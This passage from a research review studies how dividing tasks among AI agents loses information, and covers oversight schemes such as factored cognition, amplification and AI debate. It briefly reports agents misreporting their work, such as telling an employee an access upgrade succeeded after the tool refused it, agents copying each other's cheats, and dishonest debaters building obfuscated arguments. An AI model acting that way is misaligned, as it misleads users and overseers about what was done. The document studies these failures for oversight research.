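The measurements come from 600 runs of a deep-research agent, which the paper calls production traces, although the questions come from six public question-answering collections. To estimate δ, Rong He took 98,768 web addresses returned by the agent's searches and checked whether the agent ever opened each one. Among addresses that arrived when the agent still had 12 to 25 pages to open, it opened 11.0% of those that arrived when searches had returned 5 to 15 addresses, and 4.1% of those that arrived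 after 120 to 250. The fit over all such groups gives δ = 0.34 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.38). Counting the addresses that appeared in the final answer instead gives a similar 0.40.

The estimate of C uses the 550 searches that returned exactly one result. In 57.1% of them, the agent's next turn mentioned the result's address or distinctive words from its title, so C = 0.571.

### Misunderstood briefs

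An orchestrator also has to tell its workers what to do, and they may misunderstand. If a brief produces the work it asked for with probability μ, a tree with k levels of summary needs k − 1 levels of briefs, and the yield becomes

Cᵏ · μᵏ⁻¹ · N^(1−δ).

Rong He estimated μ from runs labelled according to MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Cemri and colleagues developed in 2025 from 150 expert-annotated runs. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The released collection holds 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, and a language model did most of the labelling. Failures of specification and system design occur in 58.1% of the runs, misalignment between agents in 53.3%, and failures of verification in 55.2%. Verification failures also include stopping too early and checking wrongly, so checks are missing in fewer than 55.2% of runs.

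At least one failure occurs in 75.3% of runs, and those runs have failures in an average of 2.2 of the three categories. Many runs have both a missing check and a misunderstood brief, so the shares can't show which one caused the damage. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run for this reason. Its taxonomy does not cover everything that goes wrong in correct runs, so it can't show how often the same lapses are harmless.

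Some of MAST's failures also depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares them with failures among agents that each keep a private context. Repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets have no counterpart among those agents, because these failures require a shared process. Both kinds of system have agents that delegate work and then ignore the result.

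If each brief is misunderstood independently with probability q, the chance of at least one misunderstanding in h briefs is 1 − (1 − q)ʰ. Rong He fitted this curve to the 1,012 runs with a usable count of briefs, with a separate baseline for each framework, and got q = 6.1%. That makes μ 0.939, with about one brief in sixteen misunderstood. The curve fits the two most informative frameworks reasonably well. At their median numbers of briefs, it predicts misalignment in 66% of Magentic's runs and 59% of ChatDev's, compared with labelled rates of 60% and 62%.

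Most of the evidence for the curve's slope comes from Magentic. A run that is going wrong tends to loop and send more briefs, and a long transcript gives the labelling model more places to find a fault. Both effects would make individual briefs look less reliable than they are.

### Two levels and three

On a task with 64 findings, a lone agent keeps 0.571 × 64^0.659 ≈ 8.9 of them. With two levels, each worker receives eight findings and keeps each one with probability 0.571 × 8^(−0.341) ≈ 0.281. The orchestrator receives eight summaries and loses findings at the same rate, so 64 × 0.281² ≈ 5.1 remain. Misunderstood briefs reduce this by a further factor of 0.939, to 4.7. With three levels, every agent receives four items and keeps each with probability 0.356, and the loss from misunderstood briefs applies twice, so 64 × 0.356³ × 0.939² ≈ 2.5 findings remain. Two levels therefore deliver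 54% as many findings as the lone agent, and three levels deliver 29%.

The compensating benefit is that a worker's context disappears when the worker finishes, along with any errors in it, while the top agent's context lasts for the whole task. Suppose each item that the top agent takes in is wrong with probability ε. Its context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)), because it takes in only N^(1/k) items. Rong He multiplies this by the yield to get an overall score. With ε = 2%, the 64 findings give:

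| Levels | Items per agent | Findings that reach the top | Chance of an error-free top context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8.9 | 27% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.7 | 85% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 92% | 2.3 |

Rong He finds that two levels are optimal for a working session of median size and three for one at the 99th percentile. At ε = 2%, the optimum for a million findings is still only four levels.

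The case for a second level depends heavily on ε, though, the share of items entering the context that are wrong. With 64 findings, two levels beat one only if ε is above about 1.1%. With 22, the median number of tool results in a Claude Code session, the threshold is 3.5%. Claude Code's tool calls returned an error 4.6% of the time, but that rate counts visible error messages, not wrong items that enter the context. By the paper's own account, the tool-error rate is the wrong one to use here, and the score is too harsh because it treats a single wrong item as failure of the whole task.

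The formula also assumes that a worker's summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But a summary of eight findings can repeat an error from any of them. If every such error reached the summary, the probability that all eight of the orchestrator's summaries were right would be (0.98⁸)⁸ = 0.98⁶⁴ = 27%, the same as for a lone agent. The second level therefore protects the orchestrator only to the extent that workers keep their errors out of their summaries.

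Whether an error spreads to later steps seems to depend on its kind. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested chains of Claude agents and found that tool faults did not spread, but errors of meaning did. A measure of how far those errors spread rose from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains. An agent can easily leave a crashed tool out of its report, but it can pass on a false fact without noticing because it looks like any other fact.

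Extra levels can also save tokens, because a lone agent keeps rereading a growing context. Rong He calculates that for the same number of tokens, two levels deliver more findings than one once a task has more than about 403 findings. Depending on the estimates used, 0.7% to 11.3% of the logged working sessions were large enough to be worth dividing. Agents delegated in 7.8% of the sessions, which is consistent with the model but supports it only weakly because the range is so wide.

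### Lost findings or deliberate filtering?

These figures probably overstate how much a lone agent loses, because neither measurement recorded whether the agent needed an item. They imply that it loses 55 of the 64 findings it needs, which is hard to believe of agents that often answer such questions correctly. A search typically returns ten results, and a good researcher might open one and ignore the other nine, all of which the method would count as losses. Rong He acknowledges that useless items count against C and that the size of this bias is unknown.

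Mentioning a source also differs from retaining a finding. An agent can mention a page only to dismiss it, or use a fact without naming the page it came from. A result that an agent doesn't mention in its next turn is still in its context and may be used twenty turns later, but a finding that a worker leaves out of its report is lost unless somebody asks for it. The estimate of C therefore describes what one agent attends to next, and it includes no data on handovers between agents.

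The two constants also come from different events. C comes from whether the agent mentioned a result in its next turn, and δ from whether it ever opened the page. Crowding barely affected next-turn mentions, since the agent mentioned about a third of the results whether a search returned five or 41. The decline in pages opened may also be partly because later searches follow weaker leads and return less worth opening.

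If every result the agent passed over was useless, the true C for needed findings would be 1, and only misunderstood briefs would cause losses. Two levels would then deliver 94% of what a lone agent does, and three levels 88%. The data are compatible with a loss of 6% to 46% per level, or more if agents often mention a page but omit the fact that mattered. Someone would have to mark the needed findings in advance to narrow that range.

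### When agents delegate

The evidence on when agents delegate comes from 743,819 tool calls in 8,058 sessions of actual work by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. If agents delegated to free up space in their context, they should delegate more often as it fills.

Rong He reports two failed attempts to test this with logs. The first, a simple regression, found that sessions with more tool calls are more likely to include delegation. But the log of a session that delegates also includes its subagents' calls, so delegation makes the session look bigger. The second counted only the calls before the first delegation, which reversed the result. That is misleading too, because it treats a session that delegates after three calls as very small.

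The better analysis follows each session round by round until the first delegation, using only what had happened before each round. Among sessions that had run equally long, each doubling of the material in context multiplied the odds of delegating by 0.969 (95% interval 0.954 to 0.985). So agents were, if anything, slightly less likely to delegate as their contexts filled. Most delegation came in the opening rounds.

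This method is also biased, because sessions that have run for a long time without delegating are mostly ones that would never have delegated. One comparison in the same paper also suggests the opposite. Among sessions with 40 to 160 tool results, 20.7% of those that had to compress their context also delegated, compared with 8.7% of the others, though harder jobs could explain both the compression and the delegation.

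Other researchers' recordings suggest that delegation depends heavily on the product and the model:

- In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), which covers 354 runs of each coding agent, Codex delegated early and Claude Code later. Claude Code had several subagents working at once for about half of a typical run, and Codex for about a quarter.
- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used subagents in 96.5% of its attempts to answer questions about large codebases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in 1.1%, although its software offered them too.
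- In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was free to delegate and started 4 to 20 subagents per run, but in 29 of 30 runs they wrote no code.

Anyone who compared the success of divided and undivided sessions in a mixed log would therefore be comparing different models to a large extent.

### The same task, run again

A log usually records only one run of each job, so it can't show whether the agent would succeed again. A Princeton University team tests for this by repeating benchmark tasks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, accuracy improved steadily over 24 months of new models, but reliability improved only slightly.

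Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running every task five times. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

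An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an average outcome consistency of 0.829. This implies that the agent had mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks and was always right or always wrong on the rest. On a broader measure, which also counts variation in the agent's actions and costs, GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 on these tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

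The Princeton tests did not divide any tasks, but two of the results are relevant to systems that do. Many models' confidence still doesn't reliably separate their successful runs from their failed ones, even though their average confidence now matches their average success more closely. This limits how far an orchestrator can rely on a worker's confidence to check its work. When one run succeeded and another failed, GPT-5.5's confidence was higher for the successful one 72% of the time on the customer-service tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Many models are also sensitive to the wording of instructions, and dividing a task adds instructions because the orchestrator has to write a brief for every worker.

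### Successful calls, wrong records

The 507 business workflows mentioned earlier come from Microsoft's benchmark Thinkingbox, which runs each one 20 times and compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-5.4 succeeds about as often as Claude Opus 5 on average, but less consistently. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 tasks, in none on 106, and in some on the other 160. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 20 on only 128 tasks and had mixed results on 334. Claude Opus 5 is therefore the safer choice when there is no good verifier. Retrying with a good verifier would help GPT-5.4 more, because it succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.

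Li and colleagues also examined how failures look to someone who sees only the agent's messages and tool calls. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 81%, the agent had also made at least one call meant to change the data, and in 67% the last tool reply contained no error either. Yet the database was wrong in 99% of the failed runs.

In one run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay. The agent looked up the customer's history and found two extensions in the past year, the maximum under company policy. It noted the number in a support ticket, granted a third extension and closed the ticket. Every call that changed data succeeded, so a verifier that checked only whether each call had worked would have accepted every step.

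Most failed runs are not this clean. On average across models, Li and colleagues classed 10.3% of failures as wrong updates with no unresolved tool error, and 79.9% as failures to recover from an error or an unsuccessful look-up. In one run from the second group, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, but the tool refused because the employee already had access at a lower level. The agent then told the employee that the upgrade was done. The 67% figure includes such runs if the final tool reply was clean, so checking the whole log would have found warning signs in many more failures than checking only the ending.

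This differs from the Princeton results, in which most models coped well with faulty tools, but the faults were also different. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, for example with timeouts, and an agent can often get past such faults by retrying. The access tool rejected the request because the request itself was wrong, so repeating it would not have helped.

Rejecting every run that contains a tool error is also unreliable. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this rule on 206 tasks with known correct outcomes. The rule stopped some runs that had left out a required action, but missed every run that had carried out a data-changing action twice, because duplicates cause no error. It also rejected 21 runs that reached the correct result after the agent recovered from an error.

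Comparing the final database with the correct one avoids both problems, but somebody has to specify the correct database first, and the comparison can be strict. In one Thinkingbox run, the agent correctly answered a customer's question about the status of a ticket. The run still failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold, which company policy required while the carrier looked for the missing package.

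## Experiments in dividing questions and arguments for human judges

Microsoft could grade its business workflows because it had the correct final database for each one. Nobody has a correct answer to compare against for a new transport policy or a long scientific argument, and either may be too large for one person to check. Years before agents were widely used, AI-safety researchers hoped to oversee such work by having many people or models each answer one small question.

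The research organisation Ought studied factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy can delegate to 100 more. Two levels of copies supply about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought used this to ask what such a team could do, and what it could not do however large it grew.

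Researchers keep each worker's context small so that they can record what a person does in a short, narrow task and train a model to imitate it. They can't easily do this with a year of someone's thinking.

### Training a model on divided questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) built a training method, iterated amplification, on this idea. A person, H, receives a question and asks a model, X, a few subquestions. H uses X's answers to write an answer to the original question, and X then learns to produce H's answer directly. This makes X a slightly better helper, so H can answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the answers, and it generates most of the training data.

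The method uses no answer key. H's way of splitting questions and combining answers alone determines what counts as a good answer, so splitting questions badly would train X to give bad answers.

The researchers tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. Writing σ for the rule, the decomposition is

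σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

so a model that can apply the rule ten times can help H apply it twenty times. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, because learning to split these questions is much simpler than learning to answer them. Errors still added up a little, because H and X together needed several correct answers at once. At each depth, they were slightly less accurate than X was one level down.

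But H was code in these experiments. The researchers had written a correct decomposition for every task, and questions about single facts always got a correct reply. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, Ought asked volunteers to solve problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that each need a short program to solve. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed notes and code to a player who was new to the problem. Ought reports that 98 people signed up and took 281 turns, about 47 hours of work in all, and that they solved four of the 40 problems they worked on.

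Four out of 40 is a better result than it seems. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, and the organisers expected these problems to take one player 20 to 90 minutes. Some players could not have solved their problem alone either. The experiment also had no control group working in the usual way.

The relay is more useful as a record of how handovers go wrong. Some players inherited ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading them. Turns went better when the previous player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one faulty line of code was still there at the end. Players found some remedies, including writing tests for subproblems and spending turns tidying up for the next person.

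Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people divided questions into trees of subquestions. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and usually gave each participant 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The organisers came to prefer limiting how much text each participant could read and write instead of limiting time, because the 90-second limit made people frantic.

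### Judging one step of an argument

An overseer only has to judge the answer, not produce it, and judging might be easier to divide. Ought tested this in a study published in January 2020.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert picked quotes from the review to rebut it. The argument came in three versions:

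- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and rebutting quotes.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims and each subclaim rested on quotes. One judge saw a subclaim and its quotes. Another saw the claim and its subclaims, and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true.

At least four people judged each step of an argument, and none of them saw the whole review. An argument passed only if every step passed. The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average. Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

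The claims alone gave nothing away. At depth 0, the median judge put both true and false claims at 50%, and participants who had to choose guessed correctly for 20 of 51. To turn several judges' percentages into a verdict, Ought needed two settings: which judge's figure to use (the lowest, the middle one and so on), and how high it had to be. With the best settings for each depth, the results were:

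| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which inflates the scores in every row. Even judges who knew nothing about the film appear to score 55%. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is about one claim of each kind, and Ought does not treat it as a real effect. So the study offers some evidence that people can judge an argument from its quotes, but very little that dividing the argument further helped.

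The judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, with average ratings above 50% on most steps, even those that an expert had written to be false. The best rule at depth 2 therefore relied on the most sceptical judges rather than the average, rejecting an argument if practically any judge rated any step below 23%. Using the median judge's rating and a threshold of 75% lowered accuracy to 55%, barely better than calling every claim false.

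Requiring every step to pass also explains why so few true claims passed. If the verdicts on different steps were independent, a pass rate of 10 in 24 over 4.2 steps would mean each good step passed about 81% of the time. That rate would be tolerable for one step but is far too low for a long argument.

Ought analysed errors at an intermediate setting, where nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim held that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political, that its reception was too, and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. Each seems to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second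 expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no quote can show that something is absent.

Other errors came from lost context. One argument used the words "kids" and "brats", quoted from a review, as evidence that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from the whole review but not from any 200 characters of it. Lost context also led to errors on true claims when a reviewer showed approval over two paragraphs without ever stating it. The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the twelve wrong rejections, so some of the failures are weak evidence about the effects of division.

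The sample also favoured the method, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

### Separate contexts and stated reasoning

Ought later moved from human workers to programs that call language models. In its 2022 tutorial, Ought argues for systems it calls process-based, in which people directly supervise the reasoning steps instead of the final result. This works only if the steps a model writes down are the ones that lead to its answer, a property called faithfulness.

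In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether dividing questions makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and compared three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model reasoned freely before answering. In the second method, it wrote subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then used the collected answers to reach a final answer.

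The researchers then planted a mistake in a step of the model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, they measured how far accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
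| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The suggestion result is the easiest to interpret. A worker that never sees the user's hint can't adjust its answer to match the hint, although the last step does see it and still can. Writing out subquestions did not by itself protect against the hint. A different bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A", barely affected any of the three methods.

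The evidence from planted mistakes is more ambiguous. A model that ignores a mistake may have settled on its answer beforehand, or it may have detected the mistake and worked around it. When an answer depends closely on the written steps, the reasoning may look faithful to a reader, but a wrong step does more damage to the answer, as the false records did in Santos's tax experiment.

These results come from one 2023 model, built before models were trained to reason at length, so the four-point loss in accuracy may not apply to current models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also could not see the model's real reasoning and could only test for signs of it. The benefit of a fresh context has held up better. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, handing the work to a new agent removed most of the influence of an accepted cheat.

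### Splitting a problem before understanding it

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people are bad at factoring problems, and that this was obvious from ordinary companies before anybody ran an experiment. A good division follows the problem's structure, which people don't know until they understand the problem. Production lines work because people already know how to make the product. But a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together usually do worse than one person who knows both fields, because neither knows which of their own facts the other needs. On this view, the relay failed because people are generally bad at factoring problems. Wentworth adds that using factored cognition as a general way to supervise AI requires nearly every subproblem to divide well, and a single one that doesn't can spoil the result.

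One reply is that teams of model copies differ from teams of people. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies have no conflicting interests to manage and can work one after another. The team can also be inefficient, since the model still has something to learn from if ten copies do 10% better than one. Others add that engineers have to design a good working procedure only once for every copy to follow it. Wentworth answers that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help but struggle to know who needs what information, a problem that shared goals don't solve.

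The experiments so far mostly fit Wentworth's view of where the difficulty lies, because in most of them somebody who understood the task made the split. Christiano and colleagues wrote the decompositions for their five tasks, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the one for the Towers of Hanoi, and Santos fixed the five tax subtasks in advance. Ought's experts had read the whole review before they divided an argument about it. Anthropic's research tool is a partial exception, since its orchestrator divided the search for board members by itself, but a list of companies makes that division obvious. Success with a supplied split is weak evidence that models can find good splits for unfamiliar problems, though these experiments don't prove that they can't.

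### From human workers to models

Reading time was the biggest burden in the relay, but it hardly matters for current models, which can read ten pages of notes in seconds. A model can also read an entire film review, so there is no longer any reason to judge one from 200-character quotes. Ought's slow and frustrating sessions are therefore weak evidence of how fast a team of models would be, but they remain relevant to work too large for one model to take in.

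Ought's human judges were noisy, and a lone sceptic often caught what the others missed. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model agree almost perfectly, so a panel of copies would be less noisy but would seldom contain a sceptic. Identical agents also don't always behave well together, even when they have no rivals. Vaid's agents, for example, copied one another's cheats.

Of the problems in the human experiments, failures in combining the parts carry over best to AI agents. Judges accepted a claim that its subclaims didn't together support, and the five-worker tax system failed mostly when combining its records. Similarly, 41 programmers passed along a faulty line, and later workers in the tax system trusted false records.

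### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even when people can split an argument well, somebody may split it badly on purpose. This matters most for debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. The systems divide the argument into parts, pick one they dispute and divide it again, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If each claim splits into ten, six rounds are enough to reach a single step of a million-step argument. The judge never reads the other steps, and relies on the honest debater to pick the parts that contain the flaw.

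Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions under such rules, dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues from that subclaim and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

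A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

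Judges need to know which steps to check, because checking 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument would find a single error only 2% of the time. A judge who rejected every long argument that might hide a flaw would reject honest ones too, since a dishonest debater can always say that some step is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano show partly expanded honest arguments that already have 20 to 30 steps. In one, the largest disagreement about a final step was over whether it was 96% or nearly 100% likely to be right. This small difference matters because 30 independent steps at 96% each would all be right only 29% of the time. A judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, and the judges of the film reviews were far less precise than that.

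Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or holds unless many of its steps are wrong. They think this may limit amplification as well as debate. They note that where there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out the whole argument, and nobody has to guess where the flaw is.

### Betting on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to beat an obfuscated argument without locating its flaw. The two debaters get different jobs:

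1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is, and how their truth or falsity goes together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that its probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge it directly.

In the last round, the prover's payoff is

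a · (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but v comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next layer of subclaims, so these rounds test whether the estimates are consistent.

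Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability and adds that exactly one is false. It can still be certain that the conclusion is false, because the conclusion needs all ten. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too low, the bet wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The prover's average gain from obfuscation is therefore zero, and the estimator doesn't need to find the false subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs limited extra computation and whose probabilities the prover cannot usefully distinguish from the truth.

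However, an honest prover can look the same. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can assign each one a 90% probability. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest prover gains little by betting on any one of them. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes each round, by an amount that depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

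Ten subclaims that must all be true have a ρ of 10, and a hundred have a ρ of 100. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned before they lost their majority. In the proof, the bound on the estimator's computation grows by a factor of about ρ² with each level of division. It also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. A trained model might need much less computation than this upper bound, but there is a saving over writing out the full argument only when ρ is small.

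Besides stability, the guarantee for honest provers requires them to be able to answer every subclaim they make. The two debaters also need similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide a flaw that the estimator has no way to suspect. The human judge must assess the small claims correctly, since a consistent bias would corrupt the payoff. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when it is true, which the designers accept as the safer mistake.

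The first version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main proof wrong. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version of the paper uses the definition given above. Its results are mathematical, and it leaves training actual debaters to later work.

Barnes doubts that the protocol settles the original problem. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version, she praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had described. Those examples were about telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always stay safe by rejecting both. Irving agreed. How much the protocol helps therefore depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and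 Irving prove that they do when enough independent pieces of evidence support each of the small claims that a person judges. They leave open whether judges can tell that evidence is independent, and the shared errors that Li and Hai measured suggest that agreement between several models would be a poor sign of independence.

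## Why a decomposition is hard to judge, and formal proof as the exception

Debaters, orchestrators and engineers all have to propose a split before anyone can work on the parts. Knowing at that point whether the split is good would save a lot of wasted work. Six criteria cover most of what people want from one:

| Criterion | What it requires | How a plan for the customer-records migration could fail it |
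|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Correct results for all the subtasks give a correct whole | No subtask deals with currencies |
| No redundancy | No two subtasks do the same work, and every subtask contributes something | Two workers both correct the customers' addresses |
| Correct dependencies | Each subtask starts after the ones it needs and receives their results | The worker copying invoices never receives the branch table |
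| Subtasks within the workers' ability | Some available worker can do each one | A small model has to work out the billing rules from old source code |
| Verifiable results | Somebody can judge each result by itself | "Tidy up the invoices" has no test for being finished |
| Suitable granularity | Pieces are small enough to do and check, and large enough to keep related information together | Forty workers copy one column each |

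Some planners check a few of these automatically. In *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a model lists the key elements of the user's request, looks for subtasks that cover them, and flags subtasks that overlap or contribute nothing. Overlaps often arise when several agents split a problem independently, and *D3MAS* (2025) tries to prevent them by showing every agent the whole tree of tasks. But checking the migration plan against the request wouldn't reveal that currencies are missing, because nobody at the firm was thinking about them and the request doesn't mention them. It mentions customers, invoices and the new billing software, and the plan has a subtask for each.

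The criteria also conflict. Splitting a forty-column invoice table by column makes the results easy to check, since each worker returns one column of a known length and type, but the worker who copies the amounts never sees the branch codes. Splitting the table by branch keeps each amount next to its branch code, so a worker who handles only German invoices might question amounts in dollars. However, each result is harder to check because it contains all forty columns.

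Removing redundancy can also weaken the checks. Suppose one worker recalculates every customer's balance from the old system's printed statements. A planner looking for overlaps would probably delete this subtask because it repeats work already done in the copying. But if the statements show a currency sign, this subtask is also the most likely to expose the error. A planner could instead add a subtask such as "confirm that every number means the same thing in both systems". That would make the plan sufficient, but many workers couldn't do it reliably, and no simple check could show whether they had.

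### Four difficulties

Even people who agree on the criteria can find it hard to judge a particular split, partly because very different splits can be equally good. Merge sort and quicksort, two standard sorting methods, are both provably correct, but their subtasks have little in common. Merge sort does most of its work at the end, when it merges the sorted halves. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, sorts each side, and then simply joins them. A judge who treated merge sort as the model answer would mark quicksort down, and any scoring method that compares a split with a reference risks the same mistake.

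Large proofs vary in the same way. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The theorem implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and handles each with a different technique. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, found the companies' methods similar but their bounds different. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports differences at some key steps. Anthropic's version for the proof checker Lean is about 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's is about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

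The quality of a split also depends on who will do the work. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a short proof about randomised algorithms in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). For a human reader, the hard part is an argument about probabilities. The proof also relies on the fact that if a program runs in polynomial time, so does a program that runs it polynomially many times on slightly altered inputs and accepts if any run accepts. Fortnow had left this fact out of an earlier explanation because it was so obvious.

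The difficulty is reversed in Lean. Claude could formalise the probability argument without much trouble, but the obvious fact is very complicated to prove for a Turing machine, the formal model of a computer. A planner would be right to omit that step for human readers but would have to divide it into many subtasks for Lean workers. Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. After Fortnow drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of another result about complexity classes.

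A failed run doesn't by itself show whether the decomposer, a worker or the assembly was at fault. The firm could blame the wrong German invoices on the planner who left out a currency subtask, the worker who copied the amounts without questioning them, or the person who connected the billing software without checking what unit it assumed. Any of the three could have prevented the error. The firm could learn more by replacing every subtask's result with one it knows is correct. If the whole still came out wrong, better workers would not help. Santos could trace errors in the tax study because a program had generated the right answer to every subtask, but most real tasks have no such answers.

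Finally, judging whether the subtasks are enough may require the understanding that the split was supposed to make unnecessary. To confirm this for the five migration subtasks, a reviewer has to know how the old billing software worked out currencies. A firm that delegates the migration probably hopes to avoid learning this.

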